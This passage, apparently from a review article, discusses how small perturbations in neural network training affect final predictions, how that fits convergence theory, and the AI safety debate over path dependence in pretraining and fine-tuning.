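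Disagreement between predictions is a finer measure than the barrier, since two networks in the same valley can still differ on individual images. This helps explain why Summers and Dinneen found a slower decline in sensitivity. They trained identical copies together, then gave each its own random draws for the rest of the run. The final accuracies varied almost as much when the draws diverged after 50 of the 500 epochs as when they differed from the start. Their copies also received new noise at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues perturbed theirs only once. Jordan's experiment also used a single perturbation, which caused more disagreement the earlier it came.

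### Consistency with the convergence theorems

These results are consistent with the theorems on almost-sure convergence, which do not imply that two runs on a non-convex loss approach the same critical point. Two ResNet runs that differ by a one-bit change can therefore both converge, even if they reach different solutions.

The measurements agree with the theory where it does predict a single outcome. Summers and Dinneen's linear classifiers have a convex loss, and a one-bit change did not affect their predictions. Jordan trained a linear model with a penalty on large weights, which makes the minimiser unique, and the model's test accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points between runs.

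### The debate on path dependence

AI safety researchers discuss whether small changes in training alter how the finished model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, a property they call path dependence. If it is strong, checks and corrections midway through training can have lasting effects, but two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe may get models that behave differently. If it is weak, the architecture and data largely determine the outcome, and later training may undo an early correction. Researchers who expect strong path dependence cite fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where different seeds can give very different results. Those who expect little of it cite the fact that training results usually replicate, and that models of many sizes develop induction heads, circuits that continue patterns from earlier in a text, at about the same stage. *Speculative inferences about path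 dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that path dependence in fine-tuning depends on pretraining. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often lie in separate valleys of the loss surface and generalise differently, while copies of RoBERTa, which had much longer pretraining, do not. The post therefore predicts path dependence in large models that see their training data only once. The barriers that Kwok and colleagues measured in MultiBERT and OLMo are evidence against this link with pretraining, because more pretraining sometimes made them higher. Jordan's estimates give some support to both sides, since the seed made almost no difference to accuracy on new photographs but a much larger difference on sketches.
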